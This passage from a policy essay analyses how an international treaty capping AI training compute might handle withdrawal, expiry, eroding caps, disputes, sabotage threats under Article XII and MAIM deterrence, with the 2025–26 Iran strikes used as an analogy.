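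Finke bases his four-month notice period for withdrawal on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began could resume training by the time the outsider was ready. With twelve months' notice, the member might have to wait another eight months. Finke puts four months at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements that *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analysed, so it is shorter than most. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up.

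Once either notice period had expired, it would do little to slow a forbidden training run. As the earlier calculation showed, a country with 75,000 modern chips could in theory exceed the MIRI limit in less than four hours. The notice period mainly gives the other members time to prepare. Four months might be enough for a rival that had kept its chips and engineers together, but not for one that had closed its training programmes years earlier.

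The rule for what happens when the parties disagree probably matters more than the notice period. Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could keep the cap in place by refusing to relax it. Under Finke's proposal, either could let the treaty lapse after five years by refusing to agree on conditions or an extension. A government that cared less about the cap could therefore demand tariff cuts or chips in return for renewing the treaty. Everyone would know the expiry date years in advance, so AI companies might prepare by stockpiling chips and research, a drawback of fixed time limits that Finke acknowledges.

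A known end date also makes cheating more attractive. In an earlier example, a government would gain 10 by breaking a cap but lose future cooperation worth 3 per period, or 12 in total after discounting. If both governments expected cooperation to end after five more periods, the cheater would lose only about 8, less than the gain of 10, and the cap would fail immediately. A good chance of renewal would restore most of the deterrent.

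### What other treaties contain

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has the best data on these terms. Her sample consists of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, signed between 1925 and 2004 and drawn at random from the UN's treaty collection. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) reports that most were designed to last for a limited time. Her 2016 book chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* reports that 70% had withdrawal clauses and 19% had escape clauses, which let a party set aside an obligation in specified circumstances without leaving. Some agreements had both. Only 13, about 6%, had neither kind of clause and no time limit.

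Koremenos argues that a time limit can make a commitment more reliable when governments can't predict how an agreement will affect them. A government may be willing to keep a bad bargain for five years if it can renegotiate afterwards, but break or refuse one that lasts forever. About 60% of the agreements in her sample involved high uncertainty about their effects. Her earlier article *Contracting around International Uncertainty* found that governments used time limits more when uncertainty was greater and less when time limits had large drawbacks.

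The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 shows how a limited term can help cooperation last. It raised and steadied the price of coffee by giving each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares permanently, while African countries expected their production to grow. They settled on a limited term, and later agreements changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% under the first agreement to 30.8% under the 1983 agreement. The cooperation continued for about a quarter of a century through agreements that each lasted only a few years.

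AI development is at least as unpredictable as the coffee market, so this research supports a fixed term like the one in Finke's proposal. But the statistics show which terms governments choose, and are only indirect evidence of what happens to the agreements afterwards. Governments may choose short terms for problems that are easy to renegotiate. Failing to renew an AI cap would also be more dangerous than failing to renew a coffee quota, because a few months without limits could be enough to train a system that nobody could withdraw.

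Koremenos also warns that a permanent treaty is not necessarily a serious one. Governments sometimes accept unlimited duration because the text is too vague to require much of them. She gives human rights treaties that the United States has ratified as examples. A permanent declaration that humans should control AI might be similar, since neither government would need to leave a promise that required nothing of it.

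### How a fixed cap loses force

Arms control treaties have often used numerical limits. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A 150-kiloton explosion still releases the same energy, but 10²⁴ FLOP can train a more capable model each year.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a run at the cap can do what once took

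10²⁴ × *r*ᵗ FLOP.

With the threefold yearly improvement that the MIRI draft's supporters cite, *r* is 3. After fifteen months, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. After two years, it would match a run that took 9 × 10²⁴ at the start, and after the five years in Finke's proposal, one 243 times as large as the legal run.

Small training runs would improve too. The MIRI draft doesn't require monitoring of runs below 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the cap. The table shows how soon such a run could match the largest run allowed on the treaty's first day, assuming better algorithms help runs of every size equally.

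| Yearly improvement | What a run at the cap could match after two years | When an unmonitored run could match the original cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | After 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | After 4.2 years |
| 5 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | After 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁶ FLOP | After 2 years |

These rates are only illustrative. The threefold estimate comes from a period when companies were free to look for better algorithms, so the MIRI draft's restrictions on research should make the rate lower. If AI systems did much of the research, the rate could be far higher, and inspectors would have trouble noticing it.

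Members would therefore have to lower the cap regularly to keep its effect constant. Under Article XIII of the MIRI draft, the treaty's technical body could test whether models trained within the limits were becoming too capable. Its director could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto.

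Scher and colleagues say that this requirement for consensus protects the cap from short-term pressure to weaken it. But an unchanged cap also weakens as algorithms improve. If China refused to lower the cap until the United States eased its chip controls, the existing cap would remain in force but become less effective with every month of argument. The United States could use the same tactic to demand something else. Each revision would reopen the question of what a government should get for accepting a limit, even if negotiators had avoided that question in the original treaty.

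Negotiators could reduce this problem by agreeing at the start on future cuts to the cap. For example, the cap might fall by two-thirds each year unless the Council voted to keep it higher. After two years it would be about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A government that wanted a looser cap would then have to persuade the other, and delay would no longer help it. If algorithms improved more slowly than expected, the cuts would ban some harmless training, but members could agree to skip a cut.

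A schedule couldn't anticipate a sudden breakthrough. It would also have to lower the number of chips people could keep unmonitored, since sixteen H100s would become more useful each year. Inspectors would eventually have to look for clusters of a few chips, which might be impossible.

### Bodies that keep meeting

Some terms are meant to keep officials working together while their leaders quarrel. The MIRI draft gives its technical body a director with a four-year term and divisions that track chips and check how owners use them. Routine work could then continue during a crisis without a new political decision each month.

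The evidence for such bodies is mixed and comes from a few cases. The yearly US–Soviet naval reviews survived the invasion of Afghanistan, but India has stopped attending the Indus commission and China has cancelled talks on safety at sea. Technical bodies seem to help with ordinary disputes, but they can't meet if a government won't let its officials attend.

Scheduled reviews let members complain and adjust the rules without threatening to leave. The Biological Weapons Convention and the NPT both hold them every five years. Scher and colleagues chose three years because AI changes quickly, and they think even that may be too long. Algorithms could improve so much before the first review that the technical body would have to make most changes earlier.

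Reviews can also bring in outside disputes, as happened at the NPT's 2015 review conference. But the treaty stayed in force because it didn't depend on the conference reaching an agreement. This is a reason to hold regular reviews without making the cap expire if one fails.

### Answering a suspected breach

False alarms are likely when inspectors look for hidden chips, so a treaty needs a way to settle suspicions before members retaliate. Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues hope their deadlines are short enough that members will wait for a ruling before acting.

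The deadlines would work for some hidden clusters. A thousand chips would need almost twelve days to reach the MIRI limit, so the accused state might explain itself while members could still stop the run. If the Council then called an inspection, the state would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. But a cluster of 75,000 chips could finish its run before the accused state had acknowledged the complaint.

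More seriously, the Council normally decides by consensus and must approve each special inspection unanimously, so China and the United States could apparently block inspections of their own sites and findings against themselves. The procedure might help two governments that both wanted to clear up a misunderstanding, but it would do little against one that was cheating.

A treaty can also limit how members respond to a breach. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows parties to write their own rules on this. In the MIRI draft, the Council can require more monitoring, make a violator give up chips, or call for sanctions. Unlike more monitoring, sanctions extend the dispute beyond the treaty to trade.

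Negotiators could require members to use the measures in that order, with sanctions only for a proven and serious violation. World trade rules set a similar sequence. A country that wins a dispute should normally retaliate in the same sector first, and its retaliation should be no larger than the harm it suffered. These rules limit how far a dispute can spread, although Spagnolo's model suggests that forbidding members to retaliate elsewhere would also weaken deterrence.

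There is little evidence that such limits on retaliation would hold in a dispute over a technology both sides considered vital. In a trade dispute, governments can wait for a panel's ruling before retaliating because losses from a tariff build up slowly. A government that thought its rival was days away from a decisive training run would have much less reason to wait, particularly if the rival could veto the ruling.

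## How a breach could grow into a wider conflict

If a government acts on its own suspicions without waiting for a ruling, its rival will want to respond. Suppose the United States and China have adopted a strict compute cap like MIRI's, and American analysts notice that a data centre in western China is using more power than its declared work explains. The roles could just as easily be reversed.

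### From suspicion to retaliation

Most apparent signs of a breach would probably be false alarms. Imagine that China has 1,000 large data centres, five of which are secretly used for forbidden training, and that American monitoring flags 80% of those five and 2% of the rest. It would correctly flag four sites and wrongly flag about twenty, so only about one alarm in six would be real. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes how American officials might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was really preparing a national cloud service.

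If one government raised a suspected breach privately through the treaty's technical body, the matter would stay within the agreement. The dispute would be harder to contain if someone leaked the suspicion, because both leaders would then have to defend a public position. A simultaneous crisis over Taiwan would also make analysts more likely to accept the most threatening explanation.

The United States would next ask for an inspection. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows up to 20 of these challenge inspections a year in each member's territory, by teams that both the accuser and the accused have approved. In the meantime, foreign officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. If inspections were frequent, a request would be routine, which would help keep the dispute small. But 20 inspections wouldn't cover the 24 alarms in this example, and a request to enter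 a military site would start an argument about spying.

China might refuse access to chips suspected of breaching the agreement. The United States would learn little from the refusal, since China would have reason to refuse whether it was hiding a training run or only protecting military secrets. China could still keep the dispute within the agreement by switching off the chips while the two sides negotiated over access. If the United States instead treated the refusal as proof of a breach and set a public deadline, China's leaders could comply only by backing down in front of their own people.

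Sanctions would probably follow. A ban on selling chips to the suspected operator would stay close to the subject of the treaty, but broader sanctions would involve banks, exporters and trade ministries with grievances of their own. China could respond by withholding metals, as it did in December 2024. Each government would then want the other to lift its trade measures as well as settle the original complaint, so explaining the power use might no longer end the dispute.

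If sanctions failed and American officials thought time was running out, they might try sabotage. If a cyberattack spoiled one training run, China could repair the damage without having to respond in public. An attack that killed engineers, cut off a city's electricity or damaged military computers in the same building as the AI computers would be much harder to ignore. If China retaliated against American data centres, both governments would wonder whether each technical failure was an attack.

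### What Article XII would permit

Article XII of the MIRI draft would authorise some of this sabotage. A member could take "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that any state or group was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or was about to. These could include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which they think may have to cover pre-emptive action because the threat could develop quickly. This reading is contested, since the charter mentions self-defence only "if an armed attack occurs".

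The draft sets several conditions:

- The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- The acting state must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
- It may not use the action as a pretext for regime change, taking territory or resources, or pursuing broader military aims.
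- It must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, when the target has verifiably given up or destroyed the chips, or when the acting state itself decides that the threat has passed.
- Members promise not to treat an action that meets these conditions as a provocation, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions.

Most arms control treaties leave such threats implicit. Scher and colleagues include them because they think that a clear threat deters better and that written limits make abuse harder.

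The limits on members' actions have gaps. A member could act without the Executive Council's permission. The Council would review the action afterwards, but the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. The emergency exception could also cover most serious cases, because a large cluster could exceed the MIRI limit within hours.

A nuclear-armed state would be least likely to honour the condition that it not retaliate. That promise covers only actions that meet the other conditions, and the target would judge for itself whether they had been met. If China were innocent, it would regard an American strike as an unprovoked attack. If it were cheating, it would already have broken the treaty and might see little reason to honour this part of it. If China instead bombed a data centre in Virginia on suspicion of cheating, an American president would have to tell voters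 that the treaty ruled out any response.

A nuclear-armed target might hold back even if it hadn't promised to, for fear of a larger war. India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, stopped fighting after four days in May 2025 without having made such a promise. A government could most easily ignore a secret cyberattack or the seizure of smuggled chips in a third country, because it could avoid acknowledging either one.

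The risk of retaliation could also deter a state from enforcing the cap. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and sabotage would delay a forbidden project enough to cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 6%. The sabotage would prevent 4 units of harm on average. If a nuclear war would also do 100 units of harm, the sabotage would be worthwhile only if its chance of causing one were below 4%. If only one suspected breach in six is real, and the attacker can't tell which, that limit falls to about 0.7%. A threat of force is therefore more believable after an inspection has confirmed the breach, which gives a cheater a strong reason to keep inspectors out.

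### Deterrence without a treaty

Governments might threaten sabotage even if no treaty authorised it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and that a state that lost control of one could destroy them. Rivals wouldn't trust promises of restraint, so they would disable a threatening project before it was finished. If every state expected this, none would try to get far ahead.

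Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state threatens to stop a rival's AI project in advance, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in mutual assured destruction (MAD). Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their threats more predictable by agreeing on an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes. They also propose putting data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

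Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the case for deterrence into three steps. China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, it must then attack American AI projects, and the United States must back down. He puts the probabilities at about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming that the earlier steps hold. Together, they imply about a 25% chance that such threats or attacks would delay AI development by six months or more. These are personal estimates, but they show why threats that seem plausible at each step may still fail to prevent a race.

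Much of the debate is about whether states could detect a rival's project in time to respond. Arnold points out that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because better algorithms had reduced the computing power it needed. A state that watched only chips and data centres could miss an advance like that. It might also have to monitor many companies at once, and the rival could suspect the state's spies of trying to steal the technology. If a breakthrough took only days, the state might have no time to respond.

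Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most forecasts give states months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. They also argue that poor visibility would make a race dangerous with or without MAIM. That fairly answers people who blame MAIM for the danger, but it doesn't show that a state could tell a real threat from a false alarm.

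In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis, who helped draft the MIRI treaty, argues that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with their own spies and cyber forces and add inspections later. The early years would then be the most dangerous, because states would be able to attack but would know little about what they were attacking.

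States would also have to agree on what triggers an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors, as the trigger. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, objects that this is much less clear than a nuclear attack. Abecassis adds that AI will take over research gradually, so a state could approach that threshold in steps too small to justify a strike. By the time the state had clearly crossed the threshold, it might be too late for others to stop it.

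Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be. No rival has taken down the American power grid. But few governments have much to gain from causing a blackout in peacetime, whereas an AI company has a commercial reason to automate a little more of its research every month, so a vague threat is less likely to stop it.

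Sabotage might also be too weak to stop a rival's AI development. Abecassis estimates that the Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. AI developers can restart from a saved copy of a model after an attack. In war games he has attended, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never stopped it. He concludes that an attacker would have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which would risk a much wider conflict.

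In a related objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, RAND researchers argue that a government loses about as much by giving up its project as by having an enemy destroy it, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of attack would still force the government to spend time and money on protection. They add that ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions and give others better grounds for stronger action.

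Better security for AI projects could make threats of sabotage more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks, MAIM would depend on missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to strike a delicate balance, keeping out terrorists while leaving rival governments able to see and disrupt the work. They rate the risk of war as high under mutual threats of sabotage and low under the coordinated halt they favour.

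A treaty could reduce these problems by providing inspections and an agreed trigger, but either side could still attack. Delaney notes that if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, strikes on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish. Facilities covered by the cap could thus become targets in a war that began over something else.

### Limited force against Iran

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The strikes of June 2025 looked fairly limited at that point, although they had targeted military sites as well as nuclear ones. Israel began bombing on 13 June, the United States joined nine days later, and the fighting lasted twelve days in all.

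The strikes made it harder to find out what remained of Iran's nuclear program. The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks* reports that Iran had agreed to let inspectors into an enrichment plant at Isfahan but cancelled the visit when Israel attacked. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law. Inspectors later visited most of the undamaged sites, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones. It told the agency in February 2026 that normal inspections there were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to JNS's *IAEA*. The agency couldn't say whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium.

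At the end of that month the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, during negotiations. The Indian Express' *The status of Iran’s nuclear programme* reported that Donald Trump described the aim as "eliminating imminent threats from the Iranian regime", a goal that went well beyond enrichment. His government had also demanded that Iran cut back its long-range missiles and stop supporting armed groups. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, and explosions were reported at American bases in Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar. The New Arab reported at least 8,000 deaths.

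Even the interim deal of June 2026 left inspections in dispute. The IAEA's head said the deal required Iran to give his inspectors access, according to Iran International's *Iran intentions not enough without strong inspections, IAEA chief says* (2026). But Tehran said they could visit the enrichment sites only after a final agreement, according to Scripps News' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

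The conflict stayed limited for about eight months after the June 2025 strikes. The strikes probably didn't cause the wider war by themselves, because the United States and Israel had long-standing complaints about Iran's missiles and allies, and Trump had also threatened Iran over its crackdown on protesters. But the loss of inspections let both governments assume the worst about what had survived of Iran's nuclear program.

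The same thing could happen under Article XII, which requires an attacker to stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended. If the target expelled the inspectors after the first strike, the coalition could not certify this. The attacker would then have to decide for itself whether the threat had passed, with less information than before.

A conflict between the United States and China would differ in several ways:

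| | Iran, 2025–26 | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| **Could the target answer with nuclear weapons?** | No | Yes |
| **Could it hit the same kind of target in return?** | Hardly, since it couldn't easily reach American nuclear plants | Yes, by attacking data centres |
| **What might survive a strike?** | Enriched uranium and expertise | Copies of models, hidden chips and expertise |
| **How quickly could the target recover?** | Rebuilding damaged plants could take months or years | It could move a training run if it had spare chips elsewhere |

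The danger of nuclear war should make the United States and China much more reluctant to attack each other than the United States was to attack Iran. Any attack might therefore stay small and covert. But if one of them bombed the other's data centres, the result could be far worse than the war in Iran, and even a successful strike might delay the other's AI development only briefly.

### Punishing a breach without spreading the dispute

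A government that catches its rival breaking an AI agreement can respond within AI, by demanding more inspections or exceeding the cap itself. But the rival can refuse the inspections, and if both sides exceed the cap, they are racing again. In the earlier repeated-game example, losing cooperation on the cap alone was too small a punishment to deter cheating. Tariffs or financial sanctions could deter it more strongly, but they would link the cap to the disputes that a narrow agreement was meant to keep separate. Sabotaging a data centre would also take the conflict beyond AI, because it is an attack on another country's territory.

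Negotiators could try to limit the damage by agreeing on escalating penalties in advance. A member that refused an inspection might first lose access to imported AI chips, for example, and then pay a fixed tariff on listed goods until it admitted the inspectors. Tying the penalties to the refusal would help, because everyone can see a refusal and the Council wouldn't need to agree that anyone had cheated. A fixed maximum penalty would also reassure both sides that a dispute over one data centre wouldn't become a general trade war.

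However, some governments would accept trade penalties to protect real military secrets, and a cheater might accept them to complete a forbidden training run. A higher maximum penalty would deter more cheating but put more trade at risk from a false alarm. Escalating penalties would also be too slow if each one took weeks to work and the training run took days.

Chips that need outside consent to keep running could allow a faster response. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss chips that require renewed authorisation, as well as joint off-switches. If the United States and China both had to approve each renewal, either could stop a suspicious cluster without bombing it or raising tariffs. But in a dispute unrelated to the cap, such as a crisis over Taiwan, either could also use this power to shut down the other's hospitals and factories that relied on these chips.

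Sharing control among more parties would reduce that danger. Suppose five parties have to renew the chips' authorisation, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing for reasons unrelated to the cap. If all five must agree, about 23% of renewals will fail. If any three are enough, only about 0.1% will fail, but a cheater with two loyal allies could then keep its chips running. Neither rule would affect secret chips without the authorisation mechanism, and a secure version of that mechanism is probably still years away.

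Abecassis would instead move the trigger earlier, to when advanced chips are produced or concentrated in large data centres. Governments can see a factory or a construction site more easily than a training run, and they would have months to try mild penalties before the danger became urgent. The disadvantage is that chip production and sales are the areas where an AI agreement overlaps most with disputes over export controls and Taiwan.

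Governments could also try to make a breach less dangerous, so that mild penalties were enough. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making AI infrastructure more resilient, which is nearly the opposite of leaving it open to sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threatening preventive war. Delaney notes that even a superintelligence might struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, partly because states can cut their command systems off from outside networks. A government that expected its nuclear forces to survive would have less reason to attack on suspicion. It would still need to worry about an AI system that nobody controlled, because the ability to retaliate against another state wouldn't deter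 the system.
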